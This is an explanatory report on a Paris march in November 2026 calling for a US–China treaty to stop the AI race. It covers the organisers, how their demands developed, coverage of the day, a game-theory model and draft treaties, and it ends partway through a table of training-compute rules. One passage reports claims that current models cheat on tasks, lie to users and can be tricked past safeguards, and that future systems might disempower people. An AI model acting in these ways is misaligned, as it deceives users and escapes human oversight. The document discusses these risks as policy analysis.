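# The Paris march of November 2026 for a treaty to stop the AI race

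## What was planned in Paris on 14 November 2026

Two campaign groups, Pause IA and Stop The AI Race, called a march through Paris for Saturday 14 November 2026, from 11:00 to 13:00. The route ran from the US embassy to the Chinese embassy and on to the Trocadéro, the terrace across the Seine from the Eiffel Tower. The groups demanded an international treaty to stop the race to build ever more capable artificial intelligence (IA in French). They addressed this demand to Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet in China a few days later.

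### The terms of the demand

The AI race is the competition between companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI first. The best-known American competitors are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. They compete by building frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later, so any rule about frontier models needs a way to define which models count.

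Developers make more capable models mainly through training, in which a program adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers step by step until the model does well at predicting text or solving problems. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Campaigners use the word "pause" to mean a halt to training more capable frontier models. People would keep the chatbots and coding tools they already have.

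Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, is a further stage of the same development. Several of the competing companies have named it as their goal. The two sides in this dispute disagree about, among other things, whether anyone could control such a system.

The marchers wanted a binding international treaty, first of all between the United States and China, to stop the AI race. A single company could pause on its own without a treaty, but companies mostly don't, because whoever stops alone hands the lead to the others. The treaty is supposed to address this problem.

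The organisers used "traité" (treaty) in the heading of their call, but in the text below it they asked Trump and Xi for an "accord" to stop "la course aux armements de l'IA" (the AI arms race). An accord between two presidents can be a joint statement that binds nobody, while a treaty binds states and in the United States normally needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. "Arms race" is a comparison with the nuclear build-up of the Cold War and does not limit the demand to military AI. The call is short and does not specify which activities would have to stop, for how long, which other countries would join or who would check compliance. People who wanted quite different agreements, from a temporary halt in training to a permanent ban on superintelligence, could therefore have joined the same march.

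### The route and the date

The fullest record of the plan is L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, the organisers' call as it appeared in a French online calendar of activist events. It contains this timetable:

| Time | Plan |
| --- | --- |
| 11:00 | Rally near the US embassy, by the place de la Concorde |
| 11:30 | Walk along the Seine to the Alma |
| 12:00 | Rally near the Chinese embassy, on the avenue George V |
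| 12:20 | Walk to the Trocadéro |
| 12:40 | Final rally on the parvis des Droits de l'Homme, facing the Eiffel Tower |

The plan was for three short rallies with two walks between them, ending at 13:00. Participants would stand for a total of seventy minutes and walk for fifty, covering roughly three kilometres.

The marchers wanted the American and Chinese governments to reach an agreement, so they would walk from one country's embassy to the other's. Rallying at both embassies also showed that they were not asking either country to stop alone, which tends to be the first objection from opponents of a pause. The timetable has no stop at a French ministry, the Élysée Palace or an AI company's office, because the demand was addressed to the two countries that lead the race and France was only the venue.

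The organisers explained their choice of only the last stop, the Trocadéro. According to the call, they chose it because the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights there. The General Assembly passed the Declaration on 10 December 1948 in the Palais de Chaillot, the building on the hill, and the terrace beside it is now called the parvis des Droits de l'Homme, the human rights esplanade. The Declaration is a partial precedent for what the marchers want. It shows that governments could agree on a common text at the start of the Cold War, when they agreed on little else, but it is not a treaty and did not bind the states that voted for it. The Soviet Union and seven other countries abstained. The binding covenants that grew out of it followed only in 1966 and took another ten years to enter into force. That delay makes the Declaration an awkward model for an AI agreement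 for people who think there are only a few years left.

The organisers set the date around the 2026 summit of APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific), which China was hosting in Shenzhen. Their call gave 18 November as the day of Trump's trip and mentioned his planned meeting with Xi there. The 14th was the last Saturday before the trip. A march that day could still, at least in principle, reach the two leaders' staff and the journalists about to cover them, whereas a march a week later could only have responded to the result. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on 19 November that Trump had rejected global AI regulation while Xi had called for cooperation on safety.

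In their call for the Paris march, the organisers also announced marches on the same day in three American cities, San Francisco, New York and Washington. Other lists of the day's marches differ. The call listed no march in China, so the half of the demand directed at China had to go to an embassy abroad.

### How the press announced it

At least two French news sites covered the march in advance. In *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, published on the technology site Clubic on 6 November, Boero (2026) presented it as a march for AI safety. Boero's headline describes the route as "ô combien symbolique", roughly "oh so symbolic". According to the summary below it, the marchers are responding to a call from Pause IA and demanding an international treaty.

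L'Internaute's *Manifestations du 14 novembre* (2026), the second notice, is a general guide to that Saturday's demonstrations, published on the eve of the march. It lists the march as going from the place de la Concorde to the Trocadéro between 11:00 and 13:00, and credits it to both Pause IA and Stop The AI Race. The guide agrees with the organisers' timetable on every point the two share, probably because the information came from the organisers. It therefore independently confirms only that the march was still on the programme the evening before.

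L'Internaute's guide opened with "three distinct" mobilisations in Paris: one against a bill that would presume police officers' use of their weapons to be legitimate, one against violence towards children, and a rally of the Gilets jaunes ("yellow vests") over the cost of living. It listed the AI march further down, with the routes. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant filed the march under environmental protection and under surveillance, repression and civil liberties. Neither heading has much to do with a treaty between two powers on frontier models, but both are close to objections many French activists already have to AI.

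### A crowded Saturday

The march fell in the middle of a national protest movement. On Saturday 17 October, rallies over living costs and students' grievances turned into some of the worst street unrest in years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Protests banned in parts of Paris as Macron swipes at Trump*. Masked youths fought the police and looted shops, and the French authorities admitted that they had "lost control". Four days later the government announced nightly curfews in Paris, according to Global News' *France announces nightly curfews ‘for as long as necessary’ in Paris*, while Lyon renewed its own curfew from 21:00 to 6:00. For 22 October the Paris police banned protests between 8:00 and 20:00 around the Élysée, both houses of parliament, the Louvre, the Champs-Élysées and the squares of Bastille and République. The interior ministry counted 600,000 protesters nationwide on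 17 October and 410,000 a week later, when the police prefecture imposed a route on the Paris procession, according to L'Internaute's *Manifestations du 24 octobre, en direct* (2026). Students objected that another change of route on 31 October obstructed the right to protest, according to Euronews' *31 octobre* (2026). For 14 November, the fifth Saturday of protests in a row, police intelligence forecast 30,000 to 60,000 demonstrators in Paris, including a "radical bloc" of 300 to 600, according to RTL's *Manifestations du 14 novembre à Paris* (2026). The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, expected 50 to 60 marches nationwide and planned to deploy some 70,000 police and gendarmes.

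That forecast did not concern AI. The big procession's route ran from the place de la République through the Bastille to the place de la Nation, in the east of the city, while the AI march was to stay in the west. The AI march's starting point was close to an area that the police had closed to protest on 22 October, since the place de la Concorde is at the foot of the Champs-Élysées and the US embassy is a short walk from the Élysée Palace. L'Internaute was still listing the march on the night of 13 November, whatever restrictions applied there the next day.

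### What the record of the day contains

Almost all the reporting on Paris on 14 November is about the other demonstrations. The interior ministry counted 106,000 demonstrators in France, 24,000 of them in Paris, down from 146,000 and 46,000 the Saturday before, according to an AFP report carried by Blick (*La mobilisation recule en France avec plus de 100'000 manifestants*, 2026). The youth unions behind the protests claimed 100,000 in Paris. The police forecast lay between the two Paris figures.

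La Télé's *Mouvement social en France* (2026) gives the ministry's police count of 24,000 as the number of people who marched from République to Nation against the cost of living. The AI march had a different route and was due to end at 13:00, so the count does not cover it or set an upper limit on its size.

The other reports about the day give only background to the AI march. The sun was out in Paris and the main procession stayed largely calm, according to AFP's longer account in Noovo Info's *Acte 5 du mouvement social en France* (2026). The police used tear gas in the rue de Chaligny, in the east of the city near the end of the République–Nation route. L'Internaute's *Manifestations du 14 novembre* (2026), a preview that the site had turned into a round-up by 15 November, reported 126 arrests in Paris and at least 219 in the country. La Télé reported later ministry totals of 134 and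 404. The Paris prosecutor's office said the police had kept 79 people in custody, mainly for offences linked to the demonstrations and for attacks on public officials. None of the trouble spots that the police and the agencies named in Paris was on the AI march's route.

There is very little information about the march itself. The AFP report in Blick does not mention it. Coverage of the San Francisco march lists Paris among the day's actions, which is some evidence that people gathered there, but it is not an eyewitness account. Neither the police nor the organisers are known to have published a turnout figure. The organisers had written that it was "very important" for many people to come and had asked them to register online, so they presumably had a list of sign-ups, but no figure from it is public.

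The lack of coverage is more consistent with a small march than a large one. In a city full of reporters and police, a march of ten thousand people between two embassies would almost certainly have reached the national news round-ups, but a few hundred could easily have walked the whole route on that particular Saturday without AFP reporting it. The record does not show whether the marchers kept to the timetable, who spoke at the three rallies, or whether anyone at either embassy took notice.

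## Who organised the march and how their demand changed

Pause IA is a French association, part of a movement that was already asking governments for a treaty in early 2025. Stop The AI Race, a campaign that has held most of its marches in San Francisco, began by asking chief executives for a promise and later called for a treaty.

It is a little unclear who did the work in Paris. The call on L'Agenda Militant Indépendant reads "nous organisons avec Stop The AI Race et Pause IA" (we are organising with Stop The AI Race and Pause IA), so there may have been a third, unnamed organiser, or a volunteer may have worded the call loosely. Boero credited the march to Pause IA alone. Pause IA probably handled the local arrangements, since it has an address in Paris.

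### Pause IA and PauseAI

Pause IA is the French branch of PauseAI, an international network of volunteers. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023, and in 2026 it had sixteen national chapters, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI organisations. The members want to pause the training of systems more powerful than today's most advanced ones "until we know how to build them safely", as PauseAI's *Next International Protest* puts it. The pause is meant to be temporary, but it could last a very long time because researchers have no agreed test for when they know enough to build such systems safely.

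The French association says in *Pause IA*, its profile on makesense's French jobs site, that it aims to warn citizens and public authorities about the grave dangers of the AI race and urge them to oppose it. It is a nonprofit with an office address on the boulevard de Strasbourg. Its exact founding date is unclear, but it was organising events under its own name before February 2025.

Its best-known spokesperson is Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer. He became worried after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, took a sabbatical to think about what to do, and joined PauseAI in November 2023, according to PauseAI's newsletter *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, from around the start of December 2025. He directed the French chapter until PauseAI made him chief executive of the whole network. Clémence Peyrot, previously a campaign manager at the animal advocacy organisation PAZ, took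 over in France.

In the same newsletter, PauseAI credited the French chapter with "impressive growth in numbers" but gave no membership figures. It counted about 30 articles in the French press on the chapter's protests, and podcast appearances by Fournes, many of which passed 100,000 views. Pause IA therefore seems to have been better at getting a spokesperson heard than at drawing people to demonstrations, although that is hard to confirm without membership figures.

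Fournes told PauseAI that AI companies are trying to "build a God-like entity that will basically most likely kill everyone". The organisation leading the Paris march is mainly concerned with human extinction, though some people joined over jobs or electricity use.

PauseAI had raised a total of $715,000 by December 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, or about $280,000 a year over the two and a half years since its founding. Longterm Wiki is an aggregator, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it fits the size of PauseAI's Christmas appeal that year, in which donors promised to match gifts up to €21,000. The appeal was meant to fund small stipends for volunteers and costs such as printing flyers. It is unclear how much money Pause IA has of its own.

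PauseAI's code of conduct for protesters prohibits violence. PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leadership, also tells volunteers to follow the law strictly. Stop The AI Race announced its second San Francisco march as peaceful and nonviolent, and invited people to bring their families and dogs.

### From the Paris summit to Brussels and London

PauseAI's first large effort in Paris centred on the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and AI experts on 10 and 11 February 2025. PauseAI listed protests in eighteen cities around those dates, including Paris, New York, Kinshasa and Melbourne, though it had not yet settled the details for Zürich and Milan. It complained that the summit's agenda left very little time for safety. The planned sessions covered the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

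In February 2025, PauseAI asked the delegates to work on global treaties that would rein in the companies, and to plan international bodies that could enforce them. These requests made up most of what the marchers wanted in November 2026. The main difference was that PauseAI had addressed every government at the summit, while the marchers singled out two.

Pause IA also planned a one-day conference in Paris for the weekend before the summit, according to its *Presentation Document*, a prospectus for possible partners. It hoped for more than 200 participants and at least ten partner organisations, and planned a competition for young researchers and a session on its own draft of an international treaty. The prospectus dates from before Pause IA had found a hall, so it shows what the group wanted but reveals little about what it achieved. It also shows that the French branch had its own treaty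 project well before Stop The AI Race took up the idea.

After the summit, PauseAI tried several other targets. It called a protest in Amsterdam for 13 December 2025 about ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines able to print the most advanced chips. PauseAI wanted ASML to sell only to customers who accept a moratorium on superintelligence, and wanted a Dutch regulator to check this. It also hoped that press coverage would teach people how few suppliers the chip industry depends on, which is one of the main reasons to think governments could enforce a treaty. Fournes was due to speak at a large AI conference in Paris the same week.

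On 23 February 2026 PauseAI held a conference inside the European Parliament in Brussels and called a demonstration outside it for that afternoon, asking the European Union to open negotiations on a global treaty. Five days later, its British chapter held a march in London, organised with a group called Pull the Plug and others. More than 300 people marched from OpenAI's office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta, according to a press release from PauseAI (2026). PauseAI described it as the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI.

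The London marchers asked chief executives to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international regulation. So PauseAI thought promises from companies could lead to agreements between states. Over the following months, Stop The AI Race moved from seeking company promises to seeking an international agreement.

### Stop The AI Race and its marches

Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and films about AI, founded Stop The AI Race. The campaign traces its demand to a September 2025 hunger strike by Trazzi and another activist, Denys Sheremet, outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other AI companies did.

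The first San Francisco march followed on 21 March 2026. Its immediate cause was Anthropic's decision the month before to remove from its safety policy a promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous. The marchers started at Anthropic's office and went on to OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Two days beforehand, Trazzi wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026) that he expected about 140 people and thought it would be the biggest AI safety protest yet in the United States. The coalition included PauseAI and prominent figures such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, and Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley.

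Estimates of the turnout vary. A local television report by Campbell (2026), *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, says "dozens" gathered at Anthropic's door. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, puts the turnout at "between a few dozen and a couple hundred", most of them men and nearly all white. The same article mentions AI-generated coverage of the march, illustrated with a picture of a dense crowd and a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner. The real signs were more obscure, including one that read "IT'S SMART ENOUGH".

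The campaign first announced a second march for 27 June, ending at Dolores Park. It seems to have moved the date to 11 July, because when Trazzi wrote about the march on 7 July, the speakers "from last time" were those from March. He expected about 200 people from thirteen groups. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Sloan (2026), who joined the walk from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's, put the crowd in the "low hundreds" and was pleased to find a marching band.

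Other reported totals are nearly 200 for March and about 400 for July. The March total is at the top of Transformer's range. The July total is on the high side for "low hundreds", so it is better to treat 400 as an upper estimate. Whatever the exact totals, the July march was probably about twice the size of the one in March.

Turnout was much lower than in July when the campaign rallied in San Francisco on 17 September, the last day of Dreamforce, a big annual software conference. About two dozen people came, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, a report for the television station KTVU. The comparison with July is a bit unfair, since Trazzi had announced this march only two days earlier and for a Thursday morning, when most people are at work. Still, it suggests that the campaign had at most a few dozen people who would come at short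 notice.

### What the conditional pause asks for

Until September 2026, Stop The AI Race demanded only that the chief executive of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world credibly did the same. Under this conditional pause, no company would have to stop alone.

The promise therefore requires very little of a company on the day its chief executive makes it. It also differs from the one Anthropic had just withdrawn, which depended on how dangerous Anthropic's own models were, whatever its competitors did. A conditional pause depends entirely on the competitors, and would apply even if a company thought its own models perfectly safe.

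If five developers all make the promise and four stop, the fifth has to stop too. But if none stops, nobody has broken the promise, and all five can keep training indefinitely. Somebody still has to propose a date to stop and check that everyone keeps to it. Trazzi seems to have seen the promises as a first stage, since he told Campbell that "once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause" it would become possible to enforce one.

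The value of the first stage depends on what the executives want. Some may prefer everyone stopping to everyone racing, and keep racing only because they expect the others to. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and public promises help solve it by changing what each executive expects of the others. Other executives may prefer to keep going even if everyone else stops, because they would then win. Their promises are worthless without a way to catch and punish cheating.

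Sloan wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, but came to this one because somebody could conceivably meet its demand. A chief executive could do so in one sentence. He also stressed that the marchers were not trying to outlaw language models, since businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb the ones that already exist.

### What the executives answered

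Two of the executives had moved partway towards the campaign's demand before the first San Francisco march. According to Stop The AI Race, Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. These summaries come from an announcement meant to recruit marchers, and they quote very few of either man's words.

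Even by the campaign's account, neither Hassabis nor Amodei made the promise. Being open to a pause leaves Hassabis free to decide against one. Amodei's remark was about a hypothetical race between two developers, which leaves out OpenAI, xAI and every Chinese developer. His remark is arguably a reason not to pause in the real race, and it points to the problem the campaign ran into later.

For OpenAI, Stop The AI Race pointed to the company's charter, which it read as an existing commitment to stop competing if another laboratory is closer to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work humans do). The charter is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-minded project that was about to reach AGI first and would start helping it. That project would still build AGI, whereas under a conditional pause no laboratory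 would.

The Anthropic Institute, the company's research institute, came closest to agreeing, in a statement that Sloan reproduced in July. The institute thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It promised to research systems that would let developers check that the others had stopped and that no bad actor was using the slowdown to get ahead in secret. If such systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

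Sloan thought this wording conveyed the spirit of the demand. Trazzi did not accept such wording, and argued on the campaign's website that executives who tell the public what they "expect" have committed to nothing. He is right that the word doesn't commit them. On substance the two sides were closer than the argument suggests, because the campaign's own demand applies only if the others "credibly" stop, and it is hard to see how they could do that without some form of verification. The remaining difference was that Trazzi wanted a promise rather than a forecast. This matters most when a promise becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise only months before.

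### From chief executives to presidents

Within about a year Stop The AI Race directed its demand at three kinds of addressee, first company heads, then a city government and finally two presidents:

| Date | Addressed to | Request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Hassabis | Support a conditional pause |
| 21 March 2026 | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Say whether they would stop if every other major laboratory credibly did |
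| 11 July 2026 | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Commit to stopping if every other major AI company "(and China)" does |
| 17 September 2026 | Mayor and supervisors of San Francisco | Declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city |
| 14 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Conclude an agreement to stop the AI arms race |

The March wording already covered Chinese laboratories, since it referred to every major laboratory in the world. The two words Trazzi added in brackets in the July version named China as well, which made the promise depend on a state. An American chief executive cannot deliver China's side of such a bargain, and a march on an office in San Francisco does not put pressure on the Chinese government. An executive could therefore make the July promise in good faith and never have to act on it.

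In September, Trazzi explained why he was turning to government. Over the previous week, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had both called for government intervention to slow frontier development without a general halt, but the federal government had not yet responded. So Trazzi asked the local authorities to step in, and invited employees of the AI companies to join the march from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall.

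If the executives say they want the government to set the pace, it makes more sense to march on the government than to march on their offices for another promise. But the city was an odd government to choose. The companies have offices in San Francisco but do their large training runs in data centres elsewhere, so a local ban would have covered the staff but not most of the chips. The federal government was also hostile to local rules. In 2025, according to Campbell, Trump had signed an executive order to bar states from making their own AI laws, and a city has less power than a state. The demand makes more sense as a way to shame the federal government than as a plan.

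The organisers of the Paris march tied it to the Trump–Xi meeting but did not explain why they had again changed whom they were addressing. The earlier steps suggest a likely reason. The companies had said that they could not stop without each other or without China, and two of their leaders then said that they wanted governments involved. Only an agreement that includes both Washington and Beijing addresses both points, and PauseAI had wanted treaties all along. Stop The AI Race also cites a blueprint for such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). This draft comes from MIRI, where Soares works, and proposes that the United States and China lead the agreement.

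As in the original demand, the marchers asked nobody to stop alone. But the new demand lacked the simplicity that had drawn Sloan to the July march. One person can make a conditional promise in an afternoon, and a reporter can easily check whether it has been made. An agreement between two governments takes negotiators, a text and probably years, and the two presidents could partly meet the demand in many ways that would leave campaigners arguing over whether they had won. The advantage was that the campaign was now asking people who could compel the companies to stop.

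### How they differ from Stop AI

Stop The AI Race is easy to confuse with Stop AI, another group from the San Francisco area. Stop AI had been demonstrating for about two years by the spring of 2026, according to the local news site San Francisco Download (2026), and it wants to end the AI industry. The site described Stop The AI Race's demand as narrower and "arguably more negotiable".

Under the conditional pause Stop The AI Race wanted, OpenAI and Anthropic would have kept selling their existing models, and could have resumed training if the pause broke down or ended. PauseAI would also allow training to resume, once developers know how to keep the systems under control. Stop AI's demand would leave no companies to resume it. Stop AI's members have also blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, a tactic that PauseAI US's rule against breaking the law would forbid.

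Before the July march, Trazzi shared a joke by the blogger Scott Alexander that about half the participants came from "our conspiracy", meaning people worried about superintelligence, and half from groups of the kind that oppose data centres. Alexander thought a march like this basically had to work that way. The size of the crowd is therefore a poor measure of support for the exact demand on the banner, because some marchers would have accepted much less than a treaty, such as a halt to one data centre, and others would have accepted only the end of the industry.

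## The case for a treaty that stops the race

People joined these marches for different reasons. The organisers argue that nobody can yet ensure that much stronger AI would stay under human control, and that any company or country that slows down alone will fall behind its competitors. They conclude that the developers have to stop together, and that the United States and China have to take the first step because they are ahead of everyone else.

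### Why stop before the danger is visible

Engineers do not write a frontier model's behaviour line by line, so they cannot open the finished model, find its goals and correct them. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI start from this problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that Stop The AI Race cites. They argue that nobody can predict with any certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. Current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users even though developers try to train them not to, and users can still trick them into ignoring their safeguards. These problems are comparatively easy because a developer who notices a failure can try again, which might not be possible with a system capable of outwitting and disempowering people.

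The likelihood that AI will cause human extinction is disputed. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance would justify a halt, since governments already demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly. People who doubt that AI will probably kill everyone may still find a 10 per cent chance far too high, which makes the argument easier to accept.

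When PauseAI wrote its *FAQ*, GPT-4 was the standard of comparison. PauseAI did not think the models of the time were an existential threat, and it expected that most of the next ones would not be either. But it expected developers to eventually build one that was if they kept building new models.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so developers could cross the line without noticing. Once a dangerous model exists, a treaty has to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires much more intrusive inspection. There will also be more chips in more places with each year of delay.

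The case for an immediate stop depends largely on how well tests can measure AI's dangers. If tests gave reliable warning, governments could let development continue for now and stop it later. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* presents a milder design based on this idea, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Countries would pause only when AI safety institutes, the bodies that test models for dangerous abilities, found the risks unacceptable. An immediate stop makes more sense to people who expect the tests to miss something or governments to ignore the results.

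### Why nobody stops alone

Parts of the industry accept the point about competition. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a growing consensus that progress might soon require a slowdown, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

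The same problem exists between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but if they are about right, a halt that included China would leave enough time to bring in everyone else.

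One alternative to a treaty is for the leading country to race ahead and then use its lead to work on safety. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI proposal, argues that this leaves only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. It also argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so the treaty eventually has to cover the whole world.

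The organisers differ slightly over what a country should do in the meantime. PauseAI (2024) wanted individual countries to pause immediately, above all the United States, or even just California. Its only doubt was whether anyone would keep this up for long while others raced. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Fournes similarly call a pause by one country or company "no long-term answer".

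### The race as a game between two countries

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how competition can trap two countries, and when they can get out. In it, the United States and China each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stop or race. If both stop, each gains 3. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. If both race, each gains 1. If at least one races, both countries also lose L, even if one of them stopped. L is the expected loss from uncontrolled AI, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be.

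| | China stops | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US stops** | 3 each | US: −L, China: 4 − L |
| **US races** | US: 4 − L, China: −L | 1 − L each |

If China races, the United States gets 1 − L by racing and −L by stopping, so racing is better by 1, however large L is. If China stops, the United States gets 4 − L by racing and 3 by stopping, so racing is better only when L is below 1. The same holds for China.

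So when L is below 1, racing is always the better choice. With L at 0.5, both countries race and get 0.5 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline, and a promise alone would not solve it, because either country could raise its own result from 3 to 3.5 by breaking the promise.

When L is above 1, stopping together becomes stable. With L at 2, a country that broke a joint stop would fall from 3 to 2, so neither has a reason to cheat. But racing together is also stable, because each country gets −1 and would get −2 if it stopped alone. Both would much prefer to stop together, but neither can bring that about by itself. The chief executives faced the same assurance problem with the conditional pause.

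Above 4, even a country that wins the race alone ends up with a net loss. Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), a report on demonstrators outside OpenAI, makes this point with the line "In a race to the cliff, nobody wins." But fear of that outcome isn't enough to end the race. It remains stable for both countries to race, because stopping second is still worse than not stopping.

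How much each country must trust the other to stop depends on L. Let p be the probability that Washington assigns to China stopping. By stopping, the United States gains L − 1 if China stops too and loses 1 if China races. Stopping is worthwhile when p(L − 1) is greater than 1 − p, which simplifies to p > 1/L. If L is 2, Washington must think China is more likely than not to stop, but if L is 10, any probability above 10 per cent is enough.

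Agreement then depends on assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the other side will stop. The more a government fears uncontrolled AI, the less assurance it needs, so campaigners can help by making the danger better known. Inspectors can help by raising p. Da Rui and Fournes divide the people in the race into three groups that fit this quite well. Some do not know about the danger. Others know but think the race is inevitable, and they need to see a way out through cooperation. The third group would gamble everyone's lives for a chance of winning, and a treaty has to bind them. In the game, a penalty S on a lone racer does this by making it stable for both sides to stop whenever L + S is above 1, even if the racer thinks the danger is small.

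L can exceed 1 without a high probability of disaster. If the probability is 10 per cent, L exceeds 1 when the harm from the disaster is more than ten times the one unit a country gains by racing, as the harm from extinction presumably would be.

Several papers describe the same kind of game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes in the same order as the game above with L over 1: mutual restraint, racing alone, racing together and, last, holding back alone. It argues that deterrence and cooperation reduce the risks, which raises the value of mutual restraint in its table from 3 to 5. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

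*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives an example in which the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, and considers the result equally bad whether China loses control or gains a decisive military advantage. Counting only these disasters, building is safer. But if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, holding back would be safer, even if the American government became no more generous and no more afraid of AI.

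### What the game leaves out

The payoffs in all these models are assumptions. The models show that two selfish governments could both prefer a joint stop, which is enough to answer people who call the race inevitable, but they don't establish that Washington and Beijing face such payoffs.

The value of 3 for stopping together is especially generous, since it makes a world without stronger AI almost as good for a country as winning the race without an accident. People who expect stronger AI to cure diseases and make everyone rich would choose a lower number. If stopping together were worth only 1, it would be stable only if L were above 3.

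Falling behind is also only a small loss in the game. A country that stops while the other races does just 1 worse than if it had raced too. Suppose instead that it fears military domination and would do 4 worse. It then needs p to be above 4/(L + 3). With L at 2, the confidence required rises from 50 to 80 per cent. This is roughly the position of people who take both the danger of AI and the danger from China seriously, and they would want very good inspections.

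Both countries also have the same L, and know it. If Beijing put L at 0.5, it would race whatever Washington did, and if Washington knew this, it would race too, even with an L of 10. A treaty would then need penalties, or some way of changing Beijing's mind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, the United States may be the one underestimating p, and it could persuade China to race. The paper's other two risks are losing the race and provoking a war that might turn nuclear. A war would add to the harm from racing even if the AI stayed under control.

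The game uses the same L whether one country races or two, although two rivals in a hurry would probably take more risks than one. Accounting for this could strengthen the marchers' case. If the second racer added more than 1 to L, a country would do better to stop even if the other kept racing, contrary to what nearly everyone in this debate assumes.

The game also leaves out third countries, companies lobbying their governments, secret projects and any option between a full stop and a full race. Real governments choose repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can restart its programme if it catches the other cheating. That threat is a weak deterrent if a few months of secret work could give one side a decisive lead.

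### What a treaty would contain

The call for the Paris march did not include a treaty text, but others have written proposals. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban developing AI with more than an agreed amount of compute, the computing power used in training. It left the agency that would enforce the ban to later negotiations.

In 2024, PauseAI proposed a treaty for all UN members. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would approve large training runs and the release of new models. Developers could train general AI more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if they could guarantee its safety. PauseAI counted a model as more powerful if it had over 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took over 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or was likely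 to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Frontier models passed GPT-4 long ago, so without such a guarantee, the treaty would now bar developers from training replacements for today's leading models as well as anything stronger.

PauseAI's 2024 text specifies no punishment for a state that breaks the treaty. PauseAI would lift the ban only once the banned systems were both safe and under democratic control, and never if that turned out to be impossible. The April 2026 version of the text would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the release of a safe superhuman system or the values its makers gave it (PauseAI, 2026). The treaty would then also limit what the winner of a later, safer race could do.

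The MIRI draft is much more detailed. Scher and colleagues sort training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved techniques only, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
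| Further training of existing models above 10²³ | Banned |

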